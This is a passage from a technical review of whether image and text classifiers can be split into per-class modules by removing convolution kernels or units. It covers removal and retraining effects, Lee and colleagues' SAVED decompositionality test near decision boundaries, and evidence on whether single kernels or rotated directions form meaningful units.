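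Retraining can also hide the damage from removing kernels. In VGG-19, an ImageNet network with 16 convolutional layers, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of kernels with similar weights, up to 25% of a layer at a time. Accuracy fell much more when they removed kernels from two of the deeper layers than from the rest, and in one layer removing 25% had almost no effect. They then removed 25% of the kernels from each of the two important layers in turn, froze the layers before the damaged one, and retrained the rest. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy was within one point of the original. Even with about 80% of a layer's kernels gone, it recovered to within four points. A test of whether kernels are necessary therefore has to measure accuracy before any retraining.

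Removal can also make an unimportant kernel look important, because the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Suppose kernel A outputs 3 for every image, so it carries no information about the class, while kernel B outputs 2 for cats and 5 for trucks. The next layer adds the two, subtracts 3 and applies ReLU, which gives 2 for cats and 5 for trucks. Without A, the results are 0 for cats and 2 for trucks, so A looks like a cat kernel.

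Replacing a kernel's output with its average value would fix this example, since the average is also 3. But Morcos and colleagues found that the average damaged their networks more than zero did, so they used zero throughout. One possible reason is that a selective kernel outputs about zero for most images, so replacing its output with the average adds a weak false signal to all of them. A careful test would report results with both replacements, because a result that appears with only one may come from the replacement value.

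Setting a kernel's weights and bias to zero may not remove its effect if batch normalisation follows the convolution. Batch normalisation subtracts a stored average from the kernel's output and rescales the result, which can leave a constant positive value. Researchers can avoid this by zeroing the feature map after normalisation.

Unfamiliar inputs matter less near the output. In ResNet20, only averaging and one fully connected layer follow the last convolutional layer, so removing a kernel there just subtracts its contribution from each class score. The gated network in Liang's test had also been trained under conditions similar to part of the test. During gated training, truck images passed through the network with most of the plane kernels switched off, much as they did when those kernels were later removed. The ordinary network was not trained this way.

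### Removing a whole class module

The published overlap figures suggest how a removal test would turn out for modules made by CNNSplitter or MwT. If two modules have the same size and a Jaccard index of $J$, removing all of one module's kernels also deletes a share

$$\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

of the other's. For CNNSplitter, whose corrected average is about 0.42, removing the cat module would delete about 59% of the truck module. It would also remove 57% of the whole network, and a random cut of that size might ruin cats just as thoroughly. For MwT, with an average of 0.22, removing one module would delete about 36% of another and 15% of the network. Many of the shared kernels are probably in the early layers, where damage affects every later computation.

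A gentler version would remove only the kernels that belong to a single module. If ten modules each kept a random share $p$ of the kernels, a share $p(1-p)^9$ would belong to the cat module alone. With 4,224 kernels, that is about one kernel at CNNSplitter's average retention and about 149 at MwT's, or roughly a quarter of the MwT module. MwT's modules overlap more than random ones of the same size, so the true number is probably lower. A network that lost only these kernels might still recognise cats, but the module's shared kernels could still be important for recognising them.

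The blocks in Sparse Competitive Modules don't overlap, so the removal test on them, described earlier, avoids this difficulty. But the blocks consist of fully connected units, so the test doesn't show whether convolution kernels can be separated as cleanly.

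## Tests of agreement near the decision boundary

Composition and removal tests both count correct answers, so they can miss changes that cancel out. If a composed model corrects 30 of the original network's mistakes and makes 30 new ones, its accuracy stays the same. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that equal test accuracy is not enough to show that a network has been split successfully. They compare the composed model's answers directly with the original network's, using inputs near the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches from one class to another.

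### Equal accuracy with different answers

Researchers who compress networks had already run into this problem. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compared pruned and unpruned image classifiers on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA, a set of face photographs. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the two disagreed strongly about particular images, which people also found harder to classify. *As easy as PIE* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, trains several pruned and unpruned copies and flags an input if the majority answers of the two groups differ. Majorities matter because even two networks trained on the same data can disagree, as *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models that make decisions, found that changed decisions were concentrated on inputs about which the full model was already unsure.

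*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found a more extreme case among circuits extracted to explain a model. The circuits were right equally often, but whether one was right on an example was largely unrelated to whether another was. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on an example 60.3% of the time, compared with about 59.7% expected by chance given their accuracy.

The invented example below shows how this could happen with class modules. A network and its composed model each classify 1,000 images, 200 of which lie near the decision boundary.

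| | 200 images near the boundary | 800 other images | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network correct | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Composed model correct | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Correct answers that became wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong answers that became correct | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Answers that changed | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Both models are 90% accurate, and they agree on 94% of all images. But they disagree on 30% of the images near the decision boundary, three times the limit Lee and colleagues set.

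A disagreement can correct a mistake by the original network. If all 60 changes had been corrections, accuracy would have risen to 96%, and the composed model would still have failed the test. A developer who wants a good classifier might welcome that result, but someone using the modules to explain or check the original network needs them to reproduce its mistakes too.

### What decompositionality requires

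Lee and colleagues call the property they test for decompositionality. An input is on the decision boundary of a network $F$ if arbitrarily small changes can switch the network's answer between two classes. The neighbourhood $\mathcal N_\tau(F)$ contains every input within a distance $\tau$ of that boundary. If $\hat y(x)$ is the original network's answer and $\hat y^{\downarrow}(x)$ the composed model's, the agreement condition is

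$$\Pr\bigl[\hat y^{\downarrow}(x)\neq\hat y(x)\;\big|\;x\in\mathcal N_\tau(F)\bigr]\le\varepsilon.$$

The two structural conditions concern the units, such as kernels, that each component keeps. If component $k$ keeps the set $S_k$ and the whole network has the set $S$, then

$$\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}\le\gamma\quad\text{for every pair }i\ne j,\qquad \frac{|S_k|}{|S|}\le1-\eta.$$

The overlap is the Jaccard index used for coupling, but every pair of components must meet the limit, not just the average. The experiments set $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\eta=0.3$, so the composed model may change at most 10% of the answers near the boundary, no two components may overlap by more than 0.5, and each component must drop at least 30% of the units.

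The size limit rules out full copies of the network, which would agree with it perfectly, but every class could still use the same smaller network. This happened when Lee and colleagues tried Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by its size and the activity of its input. Wanda deleted half the weights of a language model and changed only 0.97% of the answers near the boundary, but the components had an overlap of 0.994. The structural conditions are not enough on their own either, because random subsets can meet them. For example, two random halves of a network have an expected overlap of 1/3.

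Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on disagreement over the whole input space. If the models disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs near the boundary, and their disagreements elsewhere make up at most a share $\delta$ of all inputs, then they disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon+\delta$ of all inputs. The proof only adds the two shares, so it gives no reason to expect $\delta$ to be small.

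*Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) gives a condition under which an input is far enough from the decision boundary that an approximation cannot change the network's answer. An approximation that changes each score by at most $e$ can lower the winning score by $e$ and raise the runner-up by $e$, so the answer cannot change when the gap between them is more than $2e$. In one of the study's tasks, 95.5% of the inputs had a gap that large. The approximation agreed with the network on 99.2% of all inputs but on only 82.6% of those without such a gap.

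Deleting half of a network's kernels may change the scores far more than a close approximation does, leaving fewer inputs with a gap between the top two scores large enough to keep the prediction unchanged. Tests should therefore also measure disagreement far from the boundary, which Lee and colleagues do not report.

### How SAVED looks for components

SAVED, the program that Lee and colleagues built to test for decompositionality, works in four stages. In the experiments, it begins by making one component per class, though the definition allows a component to cover a group of classes. The cat component, for example, has two outputs, the network's "cat" score and the highest of its other scores. Pan and Rajan averaged the other scores, which could make a module accept pictures of other classes. Taking the highest avoids this, at least until the program removes units. The composed model picks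 the class whose component gives its own class the highest score, so at this stage it always agrees with the original network.

The second stage creates inputs close to the boundary. The program changes an input in small steps, using the network's gradients, until the predicted class changes. The last step may go well past the boundary, so the program takes the midpoint between two inputs on opposite sides, keeps the half of the interval that contains the boundary, and repeats. Ten rounds cut the distance between the two inputs by a factor of 1,024. The program combines these inputs with the ordinary data, because masks trained only on boundary inputs could fit a narrow part of the input space and fail elsewhere.

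In the third stage, the program trains a mask for each component with the network's weights frozen. Like GradSplitter, it uses on-off switches and the straight-through estimator, but it adds no heads. The loss adds a size penalty to the cross-entropy on the enlarged data set, and the default target is to remove half the units. In a convolutional network, each switch controls a whole kernel, and the program matches the selections across residual connections so that the arrays still fit together. The published algorithm trains each mask separately and has no term for overlap, although Lee and colleagues mention overlap penalties elsewhere in the paper.

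The last stage checks the three conditions. Nobody can compute the distance to the boundary directly for a large network, so the program uses the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores:

$$m(x)=F_{\hat y}(x)-\max_{j\ne\hat y}F_j(x).$$

An image that scores 5.0 for "cat" and 4.8 for "dog" has a margin of 0.2, while one that scores 9 for "truck" and 1 for "ship" has a margin of 8. The program measures disagreement on the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins.

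The margin is only a rough guide to distance from the decision boundary. An image with a margin of 0.2 can be farther from the boundary than one with a margin of 1 if its scores change more slowly as the pixels change. Lee and colleagues give a statistical bound on the gap between measured and true disagreement, but it covers only sampling error, not the error from using margin in place of distance.

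### What the experiments found

Lee and colleagues tested four combinations of network and data. Two used a small version of BERT, a language Transformer, to sort texts into the 14 classes of DBPedia-14 or the four of AG News. The other two used ResNet-34, a residual convolutional network, and DeiT-small, a vision Transformer, on CIFAR-10. The published disagreement rates, shown in the table, are all for BERT. "MI" is a pruning method that ranks units by how informative their activity is about the class.

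| Data | Method | Disagreement near boundary | Overlap | Conditions failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | SAVED's masks, equal starting values | 5.21% | 0.363 | None |
| DBPedia-14 | SAVED's masks, starting values from weight size | 12.72% | 0.922 | Agreement, overlap |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, single weights | 0.97% | 0.994 | Overlap |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, whole units | 37.95% | 0.989 | Agreement, overlap |
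| DBPedia-14 | MI, whole units | 34.91% | 0.867 | Agreement, overlap |
| AG News | SAVED's masks, equal starting values | 21.25% | 0.395 | Agreement |

Only the first row meets every condition. Its disagreement is 6.36% after adding the allowance for sampling error, still below the 10% limit. The size of that allowance implies about 14,000 low-margin texts, and roughly 730 of them changed class.

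On AG News, the allowance implies about 1,520 low-margin texts, of which 323 changed class. Those 323 are 4.25% of all the texts, so the two models could still agree on up to 95.75% overall. Lee and colleagues suggest that with fewer classes, each component has to represent a larger part of the problem, but caution that the two data sets also differ in subject and vocabulary.

The components also varied widely in the successful DBPedia-14 test. The best one disagreed with the network on 1.65% of the low-margin inputs used to score it, the median on 6.75%, and the worst on 50.72%. The composed model does much better than its worst component because the others can compensate. Neither passing the test nor the composed model's accuracy therefore shows that each module would work alone.

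For the vision networks, Lee and colleagues report only whether each condition passed, so we can't tell how badly the networks failed. ResNet-34 and DeiT-small met the structural conditions but failed on agreement when the masks removed whole units. ResNet's disagreement stayed high at every size tested, and DeiT's was lower but still above the limit. Masks on single weights could preserve the answers, but only when the components were nearly identical. Lee and colleagues also list Pan and Rajan's method as a baseline for convolutional networks but print no results for it.

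They conclude that language Transformers largely keep their boundaries when split and that vision networks often don't, perhaps because vision networks spread information about each class over many shared features. This fits other evidence of heavy sharing in ordinary image classifiers, but the contrast rests on few results. BERT passed on one of its two tasks, and its failure on the other, AG News, is missing from a summary table that lists it as passing. Both vision networks used the same data set, so the results don't separate the effect of network type from that of the task.

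### How much depends on the thresholds and the masks

DBPedia-14 would still pass if the limit were lowered to 6.4%, but not if it were 5%. AG News would pass only if the limit were raised to about 25%. Lee and colleagues do not justify the 10% limit. One way to choose a limit would be to measure how often two networks of the same design, trained from different random starts, disagree near the boundary.

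The overlap limit of 0.5 is lenient for components of this size, because random components that keep up to two-thirds of the units would meet it on average. SAVED's largest overlap among all 91 pairs of components on DBPedia-14 was 0.363, close to the 0.333 expected for random halves. The test therefore shows that the components are not near-copies, but it doesn't show that they are more separate than random subsets. The agreement condition makes the pass meaningful, since random halves would probably change many more answers, but Lee and colleagues do not report a test with random masks.

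The masking method mattered even more than the thresholds. On the same network and data, basing the masks' starting values on weight size changed the result from a pass to a failure on both agreement and overlap. Lee and colleagues explain that this start ties every mask to the same large-weight units. The result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that decompositionality depends on how a network represents classes "rather than the decomposition method itself".

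A failed search for a split doesn't prove that a network can't be split. CNNSplitter's search failed on SimCNN without ranked groups but succeeded with them. The vision results could partly reflect a similar failure. SAVED's masks also act on whole channels or on single weights, so they could miss parts that are spread over combinations of channels. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* reports much higher modularity scores for pretrained vision networks after transforming their channels into new combinations.

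### Testing class modules this way

The test applies directly to one-class kernel subsets because SAVED's masks for ResNet-34 are sets of kernels for single classes. CNNSplitter's and GradSplitter's modules are small enough on average to meet the size limit. CNNSplitter's corrected average overlap of about 0.42 is below 0.5, although some pairs may exceed 0.5. The published results don't show whether either method meets the agreement condition.

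Overall accuracy barely limits how often the original and composed models could disagree near the decision boundary. On SimCNN with CIFAR-10, the original network was 89.77% accurate and GradSplitter's composed model 88.90%. Two models can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so these two disagree on at most 10.23% + 11.10% = 21.33% of the test images. They disagree on at least 0.87%, the difference between their accuracies. The upper bound is 2,133 images, more than the 2,000 in the low-margin fifth of the test set. Disagreement within that fifth could therefore be anywhere from zero to 100%, although the upper extreme is unlikely.

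A researcher could measure agreement near the decision boundary without new training by running both models on the same images and comparing their predictions. The test should also score each module separately, as the worst component on DBPedia-14 shows.

A more informative test would use networks trained to use different units for different classes. Lee and colleagues suggest, as future work, training that penalises units that are active for several classes, so that vision networks might pass. MwT and MODA already use similar penalties, but nobody appears to have checked the resulting modules near the decision boundary.

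Nobody appears to have published a reply to Lee and colleagues or independently repeated their experiments. Lee and colleagues posted their code and 1.3 gigabytes of saved models in March 2026, which should make it easier for others to measure the missing disagreement rates for ResNet-34 and DeiT-small.

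## Whether a single kernel is the right unit

ResNet-34 failed SAVED's test when the masks removed whole kernels, and the choice of unit may be part of the reason. Every method that keeps or drops whole kernels assumes that the network uses particular kernels to recognize a class. The network could instead use weighted combinations of many kernels. Each kernel would then contribute to several classes, and no subset of kernels would separate one class from the others.

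### Two kernels, two classes and a rotation

A layer with 256 kernels outputs 256 numbers at each position in the image. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per kernel. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of kernels, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. A single kernel corresponds to a direction along one axis.

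Suppose two kernels, A and B, give these invented values before ReLU, when values can still be negative:

| Picture | A | B | $(A+B)/\sqrt2$ | $(B-A)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Truck only | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Cat and truck | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither kernel can detect cats by itself. A is 0 when a picture contains both a cat and a truck and when it contains neither, and B is 2 for a cat alone or a truck alone. The last two columns rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new value depends only on the cat and the other only on the truck. The rotation loses no information, because rotating back recovers A and B.

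Deleting kernels cannot achieve this separation. Without A, a cat alone and a truck alone both give (0, 2), and without B, the picture with both gives the same values as the empty one. But if we set the cat direction to zero and rotate back, the picture with both changes from (0, 4) to (−2, 2), the values for a truck alone, and the truck-only picture doesn't change.

### Why kernels might still be special

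If networks had no ReLU, the choice of axes would be arbitrary. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, explain this with a two-layer network $f(x)=W_2W_1x$. For any rotation $O$,

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2O^{-1})(OW_1)x,$$

so the second layer can undo any rotation of the first, and a single unit could represent anything.

ReLU acts on each kernel's output separately, which breaks this symmetry. In the example, it changes the truck's values from (−2, 2) to (0, 2) but leaves the rotated values (0, 2.8) alone, so the next layer receives different information. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) says that such an activation function gives a layer a privileged basis, a set of axes that matters to the computation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022)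 works out which changes a later layer can absorb exactly after ReLU, namely reordering the kernels and rescaling each by a positive number.

Both groups tested this on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They rotated one layer's outputs at random before ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. Brown and colleagues started from 92% accuracy and found that retraining could not undo the rotation, and that accuracy fell more when the rotated layer was deeper. When they rotated and froze one layer after another, the network did about as badly as it would have with those layers untrained. Godfrey and colleagues also tried reordering and rescaling the kernels, which lowered accuracy much less.

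The axes matter, but training doesn't always produce the same ones. Brown and colleagues reordered the kernels of one network to best match those of another trained from a different random start. Except in the narrowest networks, the matched kernels were less correlated than those of two untrained networks. So a "cat kernel" in one network may not have a counterpart in another.

### Network Dissection's rotation test

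A more direct test of the kernel axes is whether people can recognise what single kernels respond to. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a set of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each kernel, they found the threshold that only the top 0.5% of its values exceed, then used the Jaccard index over pixels to compare the image areas above that threshold with the areas labelled, say, "lamp". A kernel with an index above 0.04 for a concept counts as a detector for it, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts its kernels detect.

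The 0.04 cut-off is low: if the kernel's active areas and the lamps each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. A kernel can therefore count as a "lamp detector" and still respond mostly to other things. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off did not change how networks ranked. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

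They then applied a random rotation to the 256 outputs of that layer in an AlexNet trained on 205 types of scene. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts. When they rotated the outputs only partway, larger rotations reduced the count more. The count should have stayed about the same if most directions in the space matched some human concept, so they concluded that the kernel axes are unusual in how often they match one.

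In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on networks for scenes and for ImageNet objects, and the count dropped in both. To confirm that the rotated layer was just as useful, they froze an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy up to the last pooling step and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% without a rotation and 51.7% with one.

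This result differs from the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which retraining could not repair a rotation, because the rotations happened at different points in the network. Zhou and colleagues rotated the values after ReLU and pooling, just before a fully connected layer that could reverse the rotation in its weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ReLU discarded part of the rotated values before the next layer received them.

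ReLU also seems to align concepts with kernels. When Godfrey and colleagues ran the dissection on an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units. The number stayed about the same under rotation in a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU that normally follows each residual addition. Rotation increased the number in ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that also lacks that ReLU. But both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50, with or without rotation.

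### Content and style in ConvNeXt

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (October 2026) uses a learned transformation instead of a random one. It averages the output of a network's second-to-last layer over the image to get one number per channel, then multiplies the resulting vector by a matrix $Q$. The researchers divide the result into a block for content (what the image shows), a block for style (its colours and texture) and a remainder.

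They trained $Q$ on 640,000 images, made by repainting 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. The training loss pulls pictures of the same scene together in the content block and pictures in the same style together in the style block. They compared three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the channels, so each channel goes whole into one block.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the space and preserves all distances.
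- An invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the space, so its directions need not be at right angles.

The nearest-neighbour test described earlier, which checks whether an image's neighbours in one block share its content or style, uses 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. Writing $C$ or $S$ for the block searched and the subscript for the property matched, the scores are

$$\text{CM}=\frac{C_c-S_c}{C_c},\qquad \text{SM}=\frac{S_s-C_s}{S_s}.$$

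If the content block finds the right content 80% of the time and the style block does so 20% of the time, CM is 0.75. A score of 0 means the blocks are equally good at the task, and 1 means the wrong block never succeeds. The selectivity ratios $R_c$ and $R_s$ instead divide the right block's success rate by the wrong block's over each image's 99 nearest neighbours, so a ratio of 1 means no separation.

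These are the results for ConvNeXt Large, with CM and SM based on the single nearest neighbour:

| Transformation | CM | SM | $R_c$ | $R_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.022 | 0.195 | 1.37 | 0.97 |
| Orthogonal | 0.190 | 0.699 | 2.61 | 5.18 |
| Invertible | 0.517 | 0.833 | 8.38 | 12.90 |

CM also rises in the smaller ConvNeXt networks, from 0.040 to 0.217 to 0.461 for ConvNeXt Tiny and from 0.055 to 0.286 to 0.622 for ConvNeXt Base. Even the best of these separations is incomplete, because a CM of 0.517 means the style block still finds the right content about half as often as the content block does.

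The permutation row uses the same images, training goal and division into blocks as the other rows, but a permutation cannot mix channels. The row therefore shows how much separation comes from sorting the channels well, and any further separation in the other rows must come from combining them. A mask over kernels is the same kind of choice as a permutation, since each kernel is either in the set or out of it.

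Low scores in the permutation row could also come from a poor search. The program trains a matrix of fractions and rounds it to the nearest permutation at the end, which could miss a good sorting. The same approach did find separate groups of units in recurrent networks that had them, so it can work.

The result doesn't hold for every convolutional network. In VGG-13, the style ratio rises from 1.85 with a permutation to 13.71 with an invertible matrix, and the content ratio rises from 0.90 to 3.14. In ResNet-50, both ratios stay at about 1.17 even with the invertible matrix. The researchers suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that a linear transformation cannot easily separate. Much of the evidence on class modules comes from residual networks and VGG16, so the ConvNeXt results may not apply to all of it.

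### Whether the two results conflict

Network Dissection favours the kernel axes and the 2026 study favours other directions, but they measure different things. Network Dissection counts how many single axes match something people have a word for. The 2026 study measures whether two properties occupy separate groups of axes, so a block of 200 directions that people can't interpret individually could still score perfectly on content.

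Bau and colleagues chose their rotations at random, so their result shows that kernels are easier to interpret than typical directions. A learned rotation can still find directions that are easier still to interpret. Doumanoglou and colleagues searched, without concept labels, for a rotation under which only a few directions are active at each position, reasoning that a patch of an image can't be both car and sky. The rotated axes scored better than the kernels on extended versions of the dissection measures.

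Whether a single kernel is the right unit also depends on the network. AlexNet has a ReLU after each convolution, while ConvNeXt has none on the residual output that the 2026 study transformed. Godfrey and colleagues had already found that the kernel axes were not special there. The activation function also mattered in the 2026 study's recurrent networks. Dividing their units into two groups worked with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, but failed with tanh, which levels off in both directions. In the tanh networks, a rotation or an invertible matrix revealed the separation.

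Neither study separates one class from another. In ResNet20, the "cat" score is a weighted sum of the 64 averaged feature maps from the last convolutional layer, so "cat" already corresponds to a direction in the space of those 64 averages. A short list of cat kernels can describe that direction well only if most of the weight falls on a few kernels. Class directions can also overlap, so removing the cat direction would lower the "dog" score too if the output layer weights the kernels similarly for both classes.

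### Separation that the network does not use

A flexible matrix might create a separation that has little to do with how the network works, so the 2026 study included several checks. When the content and style labels for Swin-Base, a vision Transformer, were shuffled, every kind of matrix scored close to 0 on CM and SM and close to 1 on the ratios. Another check was an attempt to separate a handwritten digit's exact content from its category, which should be impossible because the content determines the category. The category score fell to −0.08 for the nearest neighbour and −0.84 for the nearest ten.

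These checks make it unlikely that the matrix can separate images by any arbitrary grouping. But a network trained to name objects could carry information about painting style, and the retrieval scores would look the same whether or not its output layer used that information.

The invertible matrices are more open to this objection than the rotations. Some had condition numbers of about 10,000, meaning they stretched one direction 10,000 times as much as another. Such stretching can make a variation that is tiny in the original network dominate the distances between images. A rotation can't do this, so the orthogonal row is safer evidence. For ConvNeXt Large, that row still shows clear separation, though much less for content than for style.

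In the study's recurrent networks, a direction could predict a signal even when the networks barely relied on it. The researchers trained ten networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus. They found one direction that predicted the motion signal ($R^2=0.77$) and another, almost at right angles to it, that predicted colour ($R^2=0.76$). Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

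Larger blocks of directions, found with an invertible matrix, did matter. The table gives accuracy after each removal.

| Removed | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The study scores such a result by subtracting the larger of the two unintended losses, here 3.6 points, from the smaller of the two intended losses, 31.4 points, which gives about 0.28. Random matrices with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009, and matrices trained on shuffled targets averaged 0.010. In these networks, then, the computation depends on this separation.

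The vision results have no such test. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest removing the content block to see whether object recognition fails while texture judgements still work.

### What this means for deleting kernels

Heavy overlap between two classes' kernel sets does not prove that the classes share computation. In the two-kernel example, cats and trucks use both kernels, so the Jaccard index between their kernel sets is 1, yet a rotation separates the two classes completely. Counting kernels can't show whether the high coupling of CNNSplitter's modules hides a similar separation or reflects computation that the classes really share.

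The objection to treating single kernels as units matters less for reuse, which requires only that the retained kernels be enough to recognize the class. Deleting kernels also makes the network smaller, while removing a direction from a ReLU layer's output does not, because the network still has to compute every feature map before combining them.

The choice of unit can change the results of repair and interpretation. Where ReLU follows the layer, as in VGG16, there is some reason to treat single kernels as meaningful parts, and a list of them is a reasonable place to start. In a layer like ConvNeXt's residual output, a search over whole channels may find nothing even if part of the network is specific to the class.

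A fair comparison would search one trained classifier for the part that handles cats, first among individual kernels and then among rotated directions, with the same number of dimensions in each search. Removing each part in turn and measuring accuracy on every class without retraining would show which part the network relies on only for cats. The rotated search should also be run with shuffled class labels as a control, because it has far more freedom than a search over kernel masks.
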